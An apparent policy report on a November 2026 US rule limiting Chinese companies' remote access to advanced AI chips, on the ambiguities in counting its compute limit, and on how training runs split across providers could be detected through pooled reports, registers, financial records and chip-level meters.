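If the rule averaged use over a day, anyone could rent up to about 2,275 H100s for eight hours a night and stay under the limit. Averaging over a year would allow even LARGE, because LARGE stops after 180 nights.

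Counting in full seems the more likely reading. An average has to be taken over some period, and BIS doesn't give one in its summary. BIS also says it aims to limit companies' ability to get remote access to "significant volumes of advanced SI semiconductors", which is a quantity of chips. (The rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI", following an executive order.) But BIS also writes of data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute", which could mean the amount delivered over time.

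Counting each machine in full, however briefly it is rented, would put a Chinese company over the limit if it rented 95 machines for one hour, which provides about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A company that rented 94 machines for a year would stay under the limit, though it would have about 8,700 times as much computing.

The rule is also difficult to apply when customers take turns. Suppose three Chinese companies each rent the same 500 H100s for a different eight hours of the day. At any moment, the data centre provides 7.9 million TPP. If the operator had to add up what each company could use, the total would be 23.7 million. The rule is about capacity, which supports using the lower figure, but a cautious operator might not rely on that reading.

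A bill that shows only monthly chip-hours isn't enough to determine whether an operator stayed within the limit. A bill for 184,320 chip-hours in a 30-day month could mean 256 H100s running continuously, which is about 4 million TPP, or 768 H100s running eight hours a night, which is just over 12 million. An investigator would need the start and stop times of each machine to tell which. Both rentals would count equally toward a cumulative threshold such as the EU's.

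### One customer or all of them

The law firms describe the limit differently. Wiley refers to more than 12 million TPP provided to "an entity" from one of the listed countries, which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster's use of "companies" suggests a single total for all such customers.

BIS describes the licence requirement as applying to computing for "an entity", but uses "companies" when it explains what happens if a data centre changes its customers. The word "aggregate" in "aggregate TPP" doesn't settle which BIS means, because TPP is a figure for one chip and any rental of several chips requires adding their figures together.

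Counting by customer fits BIS's aim of preventing the training of advanced models, since twelve unrelated research teams with 64 chips each can't train one together just because they use the same building. But the limit applies to what a data centre provides, which favours a shared limit. Separate counts would also let a company divide its use among several subsidiaries, unless the operator added them together again. Morrison Foerster's suggestion of separating all customers from the listed countries also makes most sense if those customers share one limit.

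The wording leaves the question open, so the safe course for an operator is to count everyone together. The results differ most for spot capacity, where many small customers share a pool:

| Chinese customers renting at the same time | Combined TPP | Counted by customer | Counted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 the size of SMALL | 1.0 million | Below | Below |
| 11 the size of SMALL | 11.1 million | Below | Below |
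| 12 the size of SMALL | 12.2 million | Below | Above |
| 190 with four H100s each | 12.0 million | Below | Above |
| 1 the size of LARGE | 64.8 million | Above | Above |

If the limit applies to all customers combined, a data centre could exceed it once 190 academics were each using four H100s. The academics would not know about each other, and only the operator could see the total.

### Linked data centres

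According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up access across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips between them. These are sites whose networks let them pool their machines, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they run as one. If two linked sites each rent 400 H100s to Chinese customers, neither reaches the limit alone, but together they do, with 12.7 million TPP.

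The definition fits a cloud provider that runs several buildings in one city as a single service. Whether it covers regions on different continents is less clear. Li and colleagues moved a spot job from Oregon to Tokyo and Frankfurt using one provider's account throughout, but a customer's program chose the regions and copied the checkpoints. The provider wasn't balancing the work between regions. A customer's decision to use two sites probably doesn't link them under the definition, and a link is even less likely if unrelated companies own the sites.

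Marketplaces that pool idle machines, such as Kinesis, are harder to classify. Their software shares resources among sites, but the owners may have no other connection and may not replicate one another's data. If BIS treated such a pool as linked, an owner with 64 chips could belong to a network that exceeded the limit and be unable to see the network's total.

### What an operator has to know

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", in the same sense as in the 2024 draft rule, so an operator can't escape it by choosing not to learn the facts. Morrison Foerster says the test applies at the time of the transaction. If an exporter sells chips to a Tokyo data centre that has only Japanese customers, and the data centre takes on an unforeseeable Chinese customer a year later, the exporter doesn't need a licence for the sale, but the data centre may then need one.

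BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, and to find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. An operator needs to check this even for a company that rents for only one night, and an email address and a payment card wouldn't be enough.

How many customers an operator has to investigate depends on whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them together, which is unsettled. If each customer has a separate limit, the operator could concentrate on those who rent more than about 758 H100s, and SMALL would rarely matter. If all customers share one limit, each small customer could use part of it.

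An operator could reduce the work of checking customers by treating every customer of unknown origin as Chinese. If those customers together used no more than 94 machines, the operator would be under the limit whoever they were. A data centre with fewer than 758 H100s and no links to others couldn't exceed the limit. Most small sellers of idle capacity would therefore have little to check under this rule.

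Resale is more difficult because the rule covers "direct or indirect" access. Suppose the Tokyo operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Japanese reseller, which rents 800 of them to a company in Shanghai. The operator's customer is Japanese, but the data centre indirectly provides 12.7 million TPP to a Chinese company. If the operator knows this, the Shanghai company counts. If it has never asked who the reseller's customers are, it risks being found to have avoided learning this. A sensible contract would require the reseller to keep such customers below an agreed number of chips and to report their peak use.

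It is also unclear whether the rule covers individuals. BIS's summary concerns companies and entities with headquarters, and an engineer using a personal account in China has no headquarters. But the rule covers computing provided "to or for" a company, so it would probably apply if the engineer used the account to train an employer's model.

Spot rental also changes too quickly for individual licences. A customer may request machines in the evening and lose them before morning, while an operator has to apply to BIS and wait for a decision. Operators would need either an advance licence covering their pool or a program that refused any request that would take Chinese customers over the limit. The program could be simple because it would only have to track which machines those customers were using at that moment, without the records of previous months' use that a cumulative threshold requires.

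### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each user. BIS doesn't think they pose the same threat to national security. This exception matters to Chinese companies with large shopping or video services abroad.

But the same chips can run a recommender system by day and train a language model at night. The bill wouldn't show the change, as with Runway's night-time research. A night's training on more than 758 H100s would fall outside the exception, but the operator might have no reason to notice it.

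Programs designed to recognise training from power use and data traffic might help, but recommender systems also need training. An operator could more easily write the permitted use into the lease and ask the customer for evidence.

### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that already provided more than 12 million TPP to companies from the listed countries have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says they must obtain it by then, so a pending application may not be enough. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions", so an operator could keep chips already installed but be unable to buy more.

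Ninety days is long enough to finish some training runs. A Chinese customer that had started LARGE's schedule on August 21 would have been halfway through when the rule took effect and could have completed the 180 nights just before the deadline.

The 90 days apply to data centres that were already "providing" the computing, so companies that reserved capacity in early November in the hope of keeping it may not qualify if the chips hadn't yet arrived. It is also unclear how the provision applies to a spot pool that exceeded the limit on a few nights in October but was below it when BIS published the rule.

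According to Morrison Foerster, some chip shipments that were already en route have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.

### Five countries that need a licence for all customers

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning someone may pass the chips on to a buyer who couldn't get a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

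The limit of 12 million TPP doesn't help buyers in the listed countries. A supplier needs a licence to give a start-up in Jakarta access to even one machine with eight H100s. An operator in Tokyo with no customers from the listed countries can run hundreds of machines without one.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement. AWS can therefore expand in Singapore more easily than a local competitor. But it would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP there to ByteDance, because the exemption covers only that requirement. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the exemption requires monthly reports, and Morrison Foerster says the chip supplier has to file them.

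Nscale's planned lease to Tencent in Indonesia would fall under both parts. Nscale is British, so it can't use the American exemption. The planned 6,000 or so GB300s would provide almost eight times the limit even if they were no faster than H100s. If Tencent used them only for a recommender system, the lease could avoid the remote-access requirement, but the chips would still need a licence to enter Indonesia.

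The rule affects researchers from countries with little AI hardware indirectly. The Kenyan team can still rent in Singapore, and its use doesn't count towards the limit. Providers there may have fewer chips to rent out if their suppliers have to wait for licences, or they may lower their prices if they lose Chinese customers and have to fill the machines they already own.

The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, so the destination alone doesn't trigger a licence requirement for chips going to Kenya or Japan. It also gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from certain foreign designers isn't subject to the strictest controls.

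### The January rule on H200s

BIS had dealt with remote users ten months earlier, when it opened a way to sell some advanced chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions on license applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200. The change applies only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies, but the B200 is too fast.

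Applicants must also have an independent laboratory test the chips, and exports to China can't exceed 50% of the volume sold to American customers. A buyer that lets others use the chips over the internet must check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the application must list remote end users.

The January list suits long rentals, such as a five-year lease of a cluster, because BIS can examine the customers' names before any chips leave the United States. A spot provider can't list next month's customers because it doesn't yet know who they will be. The November limit lets customers change from night to night, but BIS may never learn the names of those who stay below it.

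They also differ in that the January rule concerns remote use of chips that have gone to China, while the November rule concerns Chinese companies' use of chips elsewhere. Licences for H200s reportedly allowed up to 75,000 chips per Chinese customer, about 99 times the November limit. A company with such a licence could have far more computing power at home than it could rent in Tokyo without BIS's approval, although the H200s would be slower than the Blackwell chips available abroad.

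The Institute for Security and Technology is sceptical of closing the rental route while selling H200s to the same companies. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, it argues that H200 sales create "ambiguity and enforcement challenges" and help China develop better frontier models. It also calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips. Both points support closing the rental route, but the first weakens the case for combining that with H200 sales.

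### First reactions

China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 make the warning somewhat more credible.

BIS defends the rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls, since Chinese companies already needed a licence to own these chips anywhere in the world. It also argues that computing power from these chips could help develop weapons, support cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. These arguments address the complaint that the rule is arbitrary, but not the complaint that BIS had told companies for 17 years that renting was outside its controls.

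Operators that relied on that advice also have reason to worry, because BIS makes what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier data centres serving Chinese companies were legal. One possible dispute is over the existing rule that requires a licence when chips are "for" a Chinese company. BIS could argue that the Blackwell chips Indosat bought after securing INF Tech as a customer were for INF Tech from the start. Indosat could answer that it owned the chips and sold only a service.

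BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. In individual cases, BIS therefore has to interpret a limit it didn't draft.

Host countries have reasons to object to the rule, because its five-country requirement also burdens local companies with no Chinese customers. But they may be reluctant to ignore it, since BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. BIS could also add foreign companies that take part in evasion to the Entity List. To avoid these measures, a government would need a way to find out who rents chips on its territory, including at night and through resellers.

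Nvidia reportedly sets its own limit on how much revenue its customers can earn from Chinese companies, and some hardware sellers reportedly bar neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, from serving Chinese companies at all. A complete ban is easy to apply if a neocloud knows its customers, but an operator could meet a revenue limit and still break the rule. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, Chinese customers would pass 12 million TPP by using less than 1% of the chips, and their share of revenue would be even smaller if they rented at night at a discount.

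BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster lists the size of the limit and the method of adding up access as important topics for comment. BIS could remove much of the uncertainty by stating whether customers share one limit and whether the limit applies to their peak or average use. But existing services need licences by February 17, 29 days after comments close, so operators may have to choose a counting method before BIS replies.

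## Training runs divided among several sites or providers

The US rule of November 2026 adds up use across linked data centres, but most oversight relies on one company's records at a time. A developer can divide a training run among several companies, sites or countries, so that each company holds only part of the record. Anyone adding up the parts must first recognise that they belong to the same run.

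### Moving a run, splitting it and structuring

Suppose that LARGE, the example customer with 4,096 H100s for 180 nights, uses two cloud providers instead of one. It could train for 90 nights with one provider, save a checkpoint and continue for 90 nights with the other. Or it could rent 2,048 chips from each provider for all 180 nights and train one model on both groups at once. Either way, each provider supplies about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the total. Each provider sees all 4,096 chips in the first case, but only 2,048 in the second.

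Structuring means dividing use to stay below a limit. Bills alone can't prove it, because they would look the same if a customer had moved or split a run for an innocent reason.

Developers can split a training run among providers to stay under a compute threshold if each provider counts only the compute it supplies. But splitting the run doesn't change a developer's duties under the EU's AI Act, because the Act's threshold applies to all the compute used to train a model, whoever supplied it.

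Developers have ordinary reasons to divide a training run among sites, and for the largest companies the main one is electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that supplying 5 gigawatts in one place is harder than spreading the demand over several counties or states. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

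Smaller developers may divide a run because no single provider has enough chips, or because another provider is cheaper that week. Li and colleagues moved their test job between three continents to find cheap spot machines, not to avoid a rule.

Kryś and colleagues also distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors supply chips and nobody is in charge. An authority that wants to know the total can ask the coordinating organisation, but a fully decentralised run would not have one. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no run that was fully decentralised.

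### How low-communication training works

When many chips train one model, each group of chips usually holds a copy of the model and learns from different data. After every step, the groups exchange their changes to keep the copies identical, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over ordinary home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

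Low-communication training lets each group take many steps alone before it exchanges anything. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Let θ stand for the numbers that make up the shared model at the start of a round, and θₘ for the numbers that group m reaches after training on its own data. The groups then calculate:

Δ = average of (θ − θₘ) over all groups

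new θ = θ − α × Δ

The value of α determines how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, the new model is the average of all the copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous rounds' changes, which gives better results than plain averaging. Every group starts the next round from the new model. If a round lasts 500 steps, the groups communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training.

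Sites can also send less data in each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose contributors exchanged results every 30 steps and sent only the largest 1 in 64 changes, in rounded form. Each contributor kept the rest and added them to later rounds. This cut the data sent per exchange by a factor of 146, from about 290 gigabytes to 2.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average may be a worse model than ordinary training would produce. Epoch AI estimates from earlier experiments that dividing a run among eight groups has the same effect as cutting its compute by a factor of 1.5. By that estimate, matching LARGE's model from eight sites would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 8.5 × 10²⁴. Dividing the run would therefore put it above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

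The loss may be smaller than that. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found that training split among eight groups of chips matched ordinary training in tests on models with up to 9 billion parameters. In their version, developed at Google, the groups don't wait for one another. A central program combines whatever results have arrived and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. If one group loses its chips, the others continue, and the lost group catches up when it returns.

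Douillard and colleagues also tested this method with a supply of chips that varied over a simulated cycle of day and night. Four groups of chips were always available, and one to twelve more joined for part of the time. Total compute stayed the same. With twelve extra groups, training time fell by 38% with the new method and by 20% with ordinary training. With one to four extra groups, the new method still saved 10% to 25%, while ordinary training took slightly longer than with none. The models scored about the same in every case.

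The experiment used a small model with 2 billion parameters, but it shows how off-peak capacity could speed up a run that already has permanent chips elsewhere. A cumulative threshold would treat all these runs alike because they used the same total compute. Under a capacity threshold, the run with twelve extra groups would count as four times larger at some hours than at others.

### The largest public runs

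Developers have published several low-communication runs since 2025. The table compares them with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2024.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Total compute | Reported loss from dividing the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Unknown |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.5% of the time |
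| Google's largest test by compute, 2026 | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3.0 × 10²² FLOP | No clear loss in scores |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | About 35% of training speed |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not divided |

Covenant-72B used the most compute of the divided runs, about 11 times as much as SMALL, the research project with 64 H100s. That is an eighteenth of LARGE's total and less than 5% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. On MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67%, slightly above the 66% of Meta's similarly sized Llama 2, but it did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. *ImportAI 449* points out that Llama 2 dates from 2023. The two models also learned from different data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of dividing the run.

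Contributors to Covenant-72B could join and leave freely, but each needed at least eight B200s. Fewer took part than the organisers had planned, so training took more steps than expected.

Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B only in its number of parameters. It used less than 1/700 of the compute and stopped after about two days because of the cost, though Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it the largest distributed run over the open internet. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, rented 48 A100s in five American data centres from several providers and divided the model itself among them, so that each chip held only some of the layers.

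Cruz reports that the system trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. That figure excludes the pauses of about 22 minutes to synchronise after every 100 minutes of training. Including them, the system ran at about 53% of the speed of a single cluster that didn't need to pause. Orion-100B shows that the method works on a large model, but not that it can produce a good one. Macrocosmos plans to try a mix of different chips next, and spot machines after that.

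Distributed training runs can also use consumer hardware. Pluralis, another company in this field, trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about one-thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, one of the largest models of that year. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030, because independent projects would struggle to gather enough chips. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that developers could, at extra cost, assemble large runs from clusters below the registration limits proposed so far.

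### Whether there are too few providers for structuring

In 2024, Heim and colleagues argued that structuring, or dividing a training run among providers to stay below a compute threshold with each, would be difficult because few providers had enough chips. Their argument assumes a threshold slightly above the compute used to train the best existing models. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to use more than ten providers. The developer would struggle to find that many large providers, and even more to use them all without attracting attention.

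The argument is strongest for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Supplying that much in 60 days takes about 48,000 H100s, and a model trained with ten times as much compute would need ten providers of that size. Some companies outside the few American and Chinese cloud giants now operate on nearly this scale. The 15,000 B200s in Tencent's Japanese contract have about the same TPP as 34,000 H100s, and the 36,000 B200s that Aolani Cloud plans to install in Malaysia have about the same as 82,000 H100s. But these chips are for particular customers under large contracts, so other developers can't count on renting them.

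At the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, each provider would need only a tenth as many chips, about 4,800 H100s for 60 days, which many more companies can probably supply. The threshold is also well below the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so it doesn't meet the condition that Heim and colleagues set. A developer whose model needed slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP could stay below the threshold at each of two providers.

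There seems to be no public count of GPU clouds by how many free chips they have. The censuses by Hawkins and colleagues cover nine large providers and don't count chips. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with less than 2% of it in the largest single data centre. Chips are therefore spread over many sites, but a few companies may own most of those sites.

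Heim and colleagues also relied on the technical difficulty of dividing a training run, but dividing one has become easier since 2024. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication methods make structuring at several sites at once much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. There seem to be no publicly known cases.

### Records that could connect the parts

A provider can easily add up a customer's use across its own data centres. Several kinds of record could help when more than one company is involved.

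| Method | Readiness | What it reveals | States that must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reports from providers | Providers have the data but no common system | Large customers' names and hours of use | Those with authority over the providers |
| Shared customer identifiers | In use in finance | Who owns a company | Those where customers are registered |
| Workload classification | Tested in cooperative conditions | Patterns of chip use | Those with authority over the providers |
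| Registers of chips and clusters | Proposed | Who owns hardware and where it is | Chip-producing and host states |
| Financial records | In use against money laundering | Payments, including unrelated ones | Those where the customer banks |
| Whistleblowers | Available now | What an insider knows | One that can act on the report |
| Records kept by chips | Years away | Amount of work done | Chip-producing and host states |

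### Pooled reports

Suppose LARGE divides its use equally among three providers. Each supplies 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 28% of the EU's limit, so a provider that looks only for customers above 50% of the limit would not notice LARGE. If all three sent their totals to one authority, the authority could add them and see that LARGE had used 85% of the limit, whether it used the providers in turn or all at once.

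For this to work, providers would have to report customers well below the limit. If they reported every customer above 10% of the limit, LARGE would need at least nine providers to avoid being reported. Heim and colleagues' argument would then be convincing again, even at 10²⁵ FLOP.

A lower reporting threshold affects more innocent customers. Ten per cent of the EU's limit is about 694,000 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, which cost about $1.9 million at the October 2026 price. A company running 80 H100s day and night to serve its users would reach that threshold within a year. SMALL, at 0.4% of the limit, would stay far below it.

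The hours of use would help an authority interpret the totals. If a customer stops renting 4,096 chips in Tokyo and starts renting 4,096 in Frankfurt the next night, the run has probably moved. Two rentals during the same hours may be one run split between sites or two unrelated projects. Providers also measure the data entering and leaving their clusters. According to Heim and colleagues, the amount and timing of this traffic can indicate whether machines elsewhere worked on the same job. A run that moves sends a checkpoint once, while one that trains at several sites must repeatedly exchange results.

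Banks have a similar problem with cash. A US bank must add up all the cash deposits it knows one person made in a day before it applies the $10,000 reporting threshold. If a shopkeeper deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon, the bank must file a report, but the shopkeeper has committed no crime unless the purpose of splitting the deposits was to avoid that report. The bank therefore doesn't have to establish a motive to add them up, and a rule for cloud providers could work the same way.

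But the banking rule wouldn't solve the problem of runs divided among several providers. Two deposits of $6,000 at different banks produce no automatic report, because neither bank receives more than $10,000. Banks must instead notice and report suspicious activity, and US law lets them share their suspicions with one another. Cloud customers have many good reasons to use two providers, so suspicion alone would probably miss most divided runs, and pooled reporting of compute would have to go further than the cash rule.

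Heim and colleagues note that providers already exchange some customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and judge credit risk. Sharing how much compute each customer uses is more sensitive, because it would reveal a provider's best customers to its competitors, and it could also raise antitrust problems. Reporting the figures to an authority instead would keep them from competitors. If providers compared records directly, the private set intersection that Heim and Egan proposed would limit what they learned about each other's customers.

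Overseeing a run that crosses borders also requires an agreement between governments. American authorities could require reports from AWS about its machines in Tokyo, but not from a German provider about its machines in Frankfurt. The EU's Court of Justice has already struck down two agreements that allowed transfers of personal data between the EU and the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report to the customer's home government if it agreed to share some of the information with the United States.

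### Shared customer identifiers

An authority can't add up a customer's computing use correctly unless it can tell which accounts belong to that customer. A company may sign one contract in its own name and another through a subsidiary, and two providers may spell a foreign name differently. The financial sector partly solves this problem with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code linked to information about a company's owners. If cloud providers recorded this code for large customers, an authority could match the accounts without collecting the owners' birth dates and home addresses again from each provider.

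The code would be only as reliable as the identity check behind it. Heim and colleagues say that linking cloud accounts to real people and companies still needs work, and warn that AI makes it easier to forge documents. Resellers would also have to pass on their customers' codes, or each reseller's accounts would appear to belong to one large user.

An authority could use a customer identifier to add up each customer's compute, but not to tell which model it trained. A university with 50 small projects might have the same total as LARGE, so the authority would have to ask what the compute was for. In a community run such as Covenant-72B, many customers train one model, and each customer's total looks harmless. Developers could address both cases by giving every provider a reference number for the run. But this would depend on their honesty, so it would mainly help with developers who divide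 their work for ordinary reasons.

Training Covenant-72B left records that could link its contributors. They uploaded their results to storage at Cloudflare, an internet company, where all the others could download them. A program called a validator checked and scored the results and chose which ones to use in each round. The organisers coordinated and rewarded the work through a blockchain, a public ledger shared among many computers. These records can show that separate accounts worked on the same model, but a blockchain account does not have to include its owner's legal name.

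### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means using data about how a customer uses chips to tell what kind of work they are doing. The simplest version uses only the bill, because someone who rents thousands of chips with fast connections for weeks is more likely to be training than someone who rents ten. More detailed versions use power consumption and network traffic, or measurements from inside each machine, such as how busy its chips and memory are.

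Heim and colleagues propose that providers first list the few types of cluster they offer that are large enough for advanced training. Providers would then run known jobs on each type to learn what training looks like. Customers would declare what they planned to do, and a program would compare the declaration with measurements of the job. Staff would investigate if the two didn't match or the result was uncertain.

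Classification would help with an interrupted run by separating overnight training from other work on the same account, so the total would be closer to the compute used to train the model. It would not show that one night's session continued the previous night's. In a low-communication run, the work at each site looks much like a separate, smaller training run. An authority would learn that training took place at several sites but would still need the customer's identity, or records of the data exchanged between the sites, to connect them.

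Ansari considers classification usable now when customers cooperate, but says it needs more engineering when they don't. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to mislead it, and it becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several providers. The reported 95% accuracy is for telling types of AI model apart, not for recognising training. If a program with a 5% error rate checked 2,000 customers, ten of whom were training large models, it would wrongly flag about 100 of the others.

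Providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often collect these measurements already, to improve their services. The measurements can reveal when a customer trains models and on what scale, though they don't include the customer's code or data. Customers would have reason to object if a provider collected this information to run its data centre and then passed it to a government.

### Registers of chips and clusters

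A chip register would record who owns each advanced chip and every later sale or transfer, while a cluster register would record where large groups of chips are. President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, required American companies to report the location and total computing power of clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about 101,000 H100s. The strictest proposal that Rahman discusses would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, so it would cover a machine room with only the 64 H100s that SMALL uses.

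Rahman considers a register especially effective against divided runs because they are less efficient and need more chips for the same result. This is true for developers who buy their own hardware, but if LARGE rents from three cloud companies, the register would list those companies and not LARGE. The rented chips would be on the register whether they trained a model at night, answered users' questions or stood idle.

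With a register, an authority would still know which companies should be sending it reports, and it could compare those reports with the companies' hardware. A provider with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours to sell in a year. If its reports and its own use account for only 50 million, the other 37.6 million were either idle or unreported. Off-peak capacity makes this comparison less conclusive, because a provider may truthfully say that its chips were idle every night. Electricity records could help check this, since busy chips use considerably more power than idle ones.

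Anyone starting a register now would also have to find the chips already in use. Millions are in data centres, including many that smugglers took to China. States that received smuggled chips would have little reason to report them. Owners may also worry that thieves or foreign governments could use the register to find valuable hardware.

Rahman recommends combining the register with chips that can prove their location. A trusted server would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Such checks could show that a chip was still in Tokyo, but not who was renting it that night. Many chips now in use can't perform them.

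### Payments, insiders and inspections

A customer's bank may be the only company that sees the customer's payments to all of its cloud providers. Suppose LARGE declares its first 180 nights to the European Commission but hides 60 more that it bought from a reseller. LARGE's bank statements and accounts would show the payments to the reseller, about $5.4 million at the October 2026 price. If the Commission could obtain these documents, it could ask for the reseller's bills.

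Rahman argues that private companies in market economies can't easily hide spending of many millions of dollars on AI hardware. Rented capacity is harder to recognise in a bank statement because a payment to AWS may be for storage, a website or chips. A project the size of SMALL, at about $84,000, wouldn't stand out. Developers may also bypass banks by paying in cryptocurrency or using donated cloud credits. Financial records contain much that has nothing to do with AI, so searching every company's accounts for compute spending would be seriously intrusive. These records are better suited to investigating one developer than to routine monitoring.

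An insider can reveal that several accounts serve one model and why the work was divided, information missing from bills and bank statements. Rahman therefore ranks whistleblower programmes among the best countermeasures and expects them to work better as a run involves more sites, because more people have to install and maintain the machines. This argument is weaker when the machines are rented, because the providers' staff maintain them without knowing what they are for, and a small team can manage accounts in several countries with a scheduling program.

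The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports, but not of undeclared training. A whistleblower programme needs no new hardware and exposes few people's data, but Rahman expects it to achieve little against a state that trains AI in secret at home.

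Rahman also recommends short-notice inspections, which the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites from 2011 to 2022. For divided runs, Rahman advises inspecting the suspected sites together because newer training methods allow a run to continue after losing one site. Inspectors investigating a nightly rental might arrive in the morning and find the chips serving another customer, so they would learn more from the provider's logs. They would also need the consent of every country where the run had taken place.

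### Records kept by the chips

A chip could count its own operations, and Ansari reports that H100s already contain counters for these, as well as for memory use and traffic between chips. Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, not to resist a dishonest operator, so Ansari considers them suitable mainly for domestic rules and cooperative providers.

Stronger designs would build the meter into the chip or put it in a sealed enclosure. One proposal spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block would allow only a set amount of computing before it needed a new licence. Another proposal places a separate processor between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could monitor all instructions and data. This processor would be easier to protect,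 but nobody has shown how much it would slow the chip down.

LARGE's total could be anywhere from 4.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on the share of peak speed its chips reach. A meter would remove that uncertainty and keep counting correctly through spot interruptions, although it would include repeated work. But by itself it would give a total for each chip, not for the model. A rented H100 might serve four customers in a day, and LARGE might get different chips every night.

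A signed record attached to the checkpoint would be more useful. When LARGE stopped for the night, the chips would sign a record of how much compute they had added, and the next night's chips would continue from that figure. The total would stay with the model when it moved from Tokyo to Frankfurt, or from one provider to another. Heim and colleagues hope for training records of this kind, which an inspector could check without seeing the code or data. Sites that trained at the same time would each certify their share, and the program that combined their results would have to combine the records too.

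The loss of privacy could be small if the record contained only the total and a code for the model. Monitoring every instruction would require much stricter limits on what data left the chip. States would also have to agree on who could read the records and who issued licences, because a government that could switch off another country's chips would have great power over that country.

Ansari finds these methods the least mature. He or she cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies had started in December 2026, the records would be widely available between 2032 and 2034. Until then, customers could rent older chips without meters.
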